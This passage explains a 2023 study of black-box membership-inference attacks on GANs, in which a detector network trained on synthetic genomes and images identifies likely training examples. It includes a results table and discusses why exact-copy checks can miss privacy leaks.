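### Identifying training examples from samples alone

A generator that makes no copies can still reveal which examples were in its training set. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023), in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, considered an attacker who has samples from a GAN and some fresh real data, but no access to either of the GAN's networks. The attacker trains a new network, the detector, to output 1 for generated examples and 0 for real ones. The attacker then runs the detector on candidate examples, and those with high scores are the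 best guesses for members of the training set. The neural network divergence also uses a newly trained network, but it gives one score for the whole generator rather than one for each candidate.

The attack has a theoretical justification in a simplified case. Suppose the generator samples from the true distribution p with probability β and replays its training set, with distribution t, the rest of the time. Its own distribution is then q = βp + (1 − β)t. The ideal detector outputs q/(q + p), which rises with

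$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \beta + (1-\beta)\,\frac{t(x)}{p(x)}$$

Sorting candidates by the detector's score therefore ranks them by t/p, the ratio of a candidate's likelihood as a training example to its likelihood as a fresh one. No other ranking identifies more training examples at the same false-alarm rate.

Olagoke and colleagues trained GANs on human genetic data from two databases, 1000 Genomes and dbGaP, with each person represented by 805 to 10,000 genetic variants. They generated at least a million synthetic genomes and found no exact copy of a training genome. Detectors still distinguished generated from real genomes with at least 93% accuracy, so they must have relied largely on faults other than copying.

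The attacks still worked to some extent. The table gives the share of training genomes that each attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the other genomes as training data. Random guessing would identify 1% of the training genomes.

| GAN, database and number of variants | Distance | Relative distance | Detector | Augmented detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, 1000 Genomes, 805 | 1.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
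| Original GAN, 1000 Genomes, 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| WGAN-GP, dbGaP, 805 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| WGAN-GP, dbGaP, 5,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| WGAN-GP, dbGaP, 10,000 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

"Distance" is the number of variants in which a candidate genome differs from the nearest synthetic genome. "Relative distance" subtracts the candidate's distance to the nearest genome in the attacker's real data, which corrects for people whose genomes are unusual. The augmented detector receives the candidate genome, distances of this kind, and an estimate of q/p.

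The plain distance was nearly useless in every row. A hospital that checked its synthetic records only for exact copies and suspiciously small distances before releasing them could therefore have missed a leak that the augmented detector finds. The exact-copy check is especially lenient, because a genome that matched a training genome in 9,999 of 10,000 variants would pass. But the relative distance beat both detectors in the first row, so the plain distance fails partly because it has no reference.

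The harm from such a leak depends on what share of the candidates were in the training set. With 500 training genomes and 500 others, the 6.4% attack would correctly flag 32 people and wrongly flag five. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training set, it would correctly flag about six and wrongly flag 99.

For GANs trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attacks were much weaker. At the same false-alarm rate, the best attack on BigGAN identified 2.2% of the training images tested. If half of the 2,000 test images were training images, that is about 22 correct identifications and ten false ones. Luck may explain part of the difference, since this was the best of several attacks on the same images. Olagoke and colleagues leave open whether GANs really leak less than diffusion models or whether nobody has yet found the right attack.
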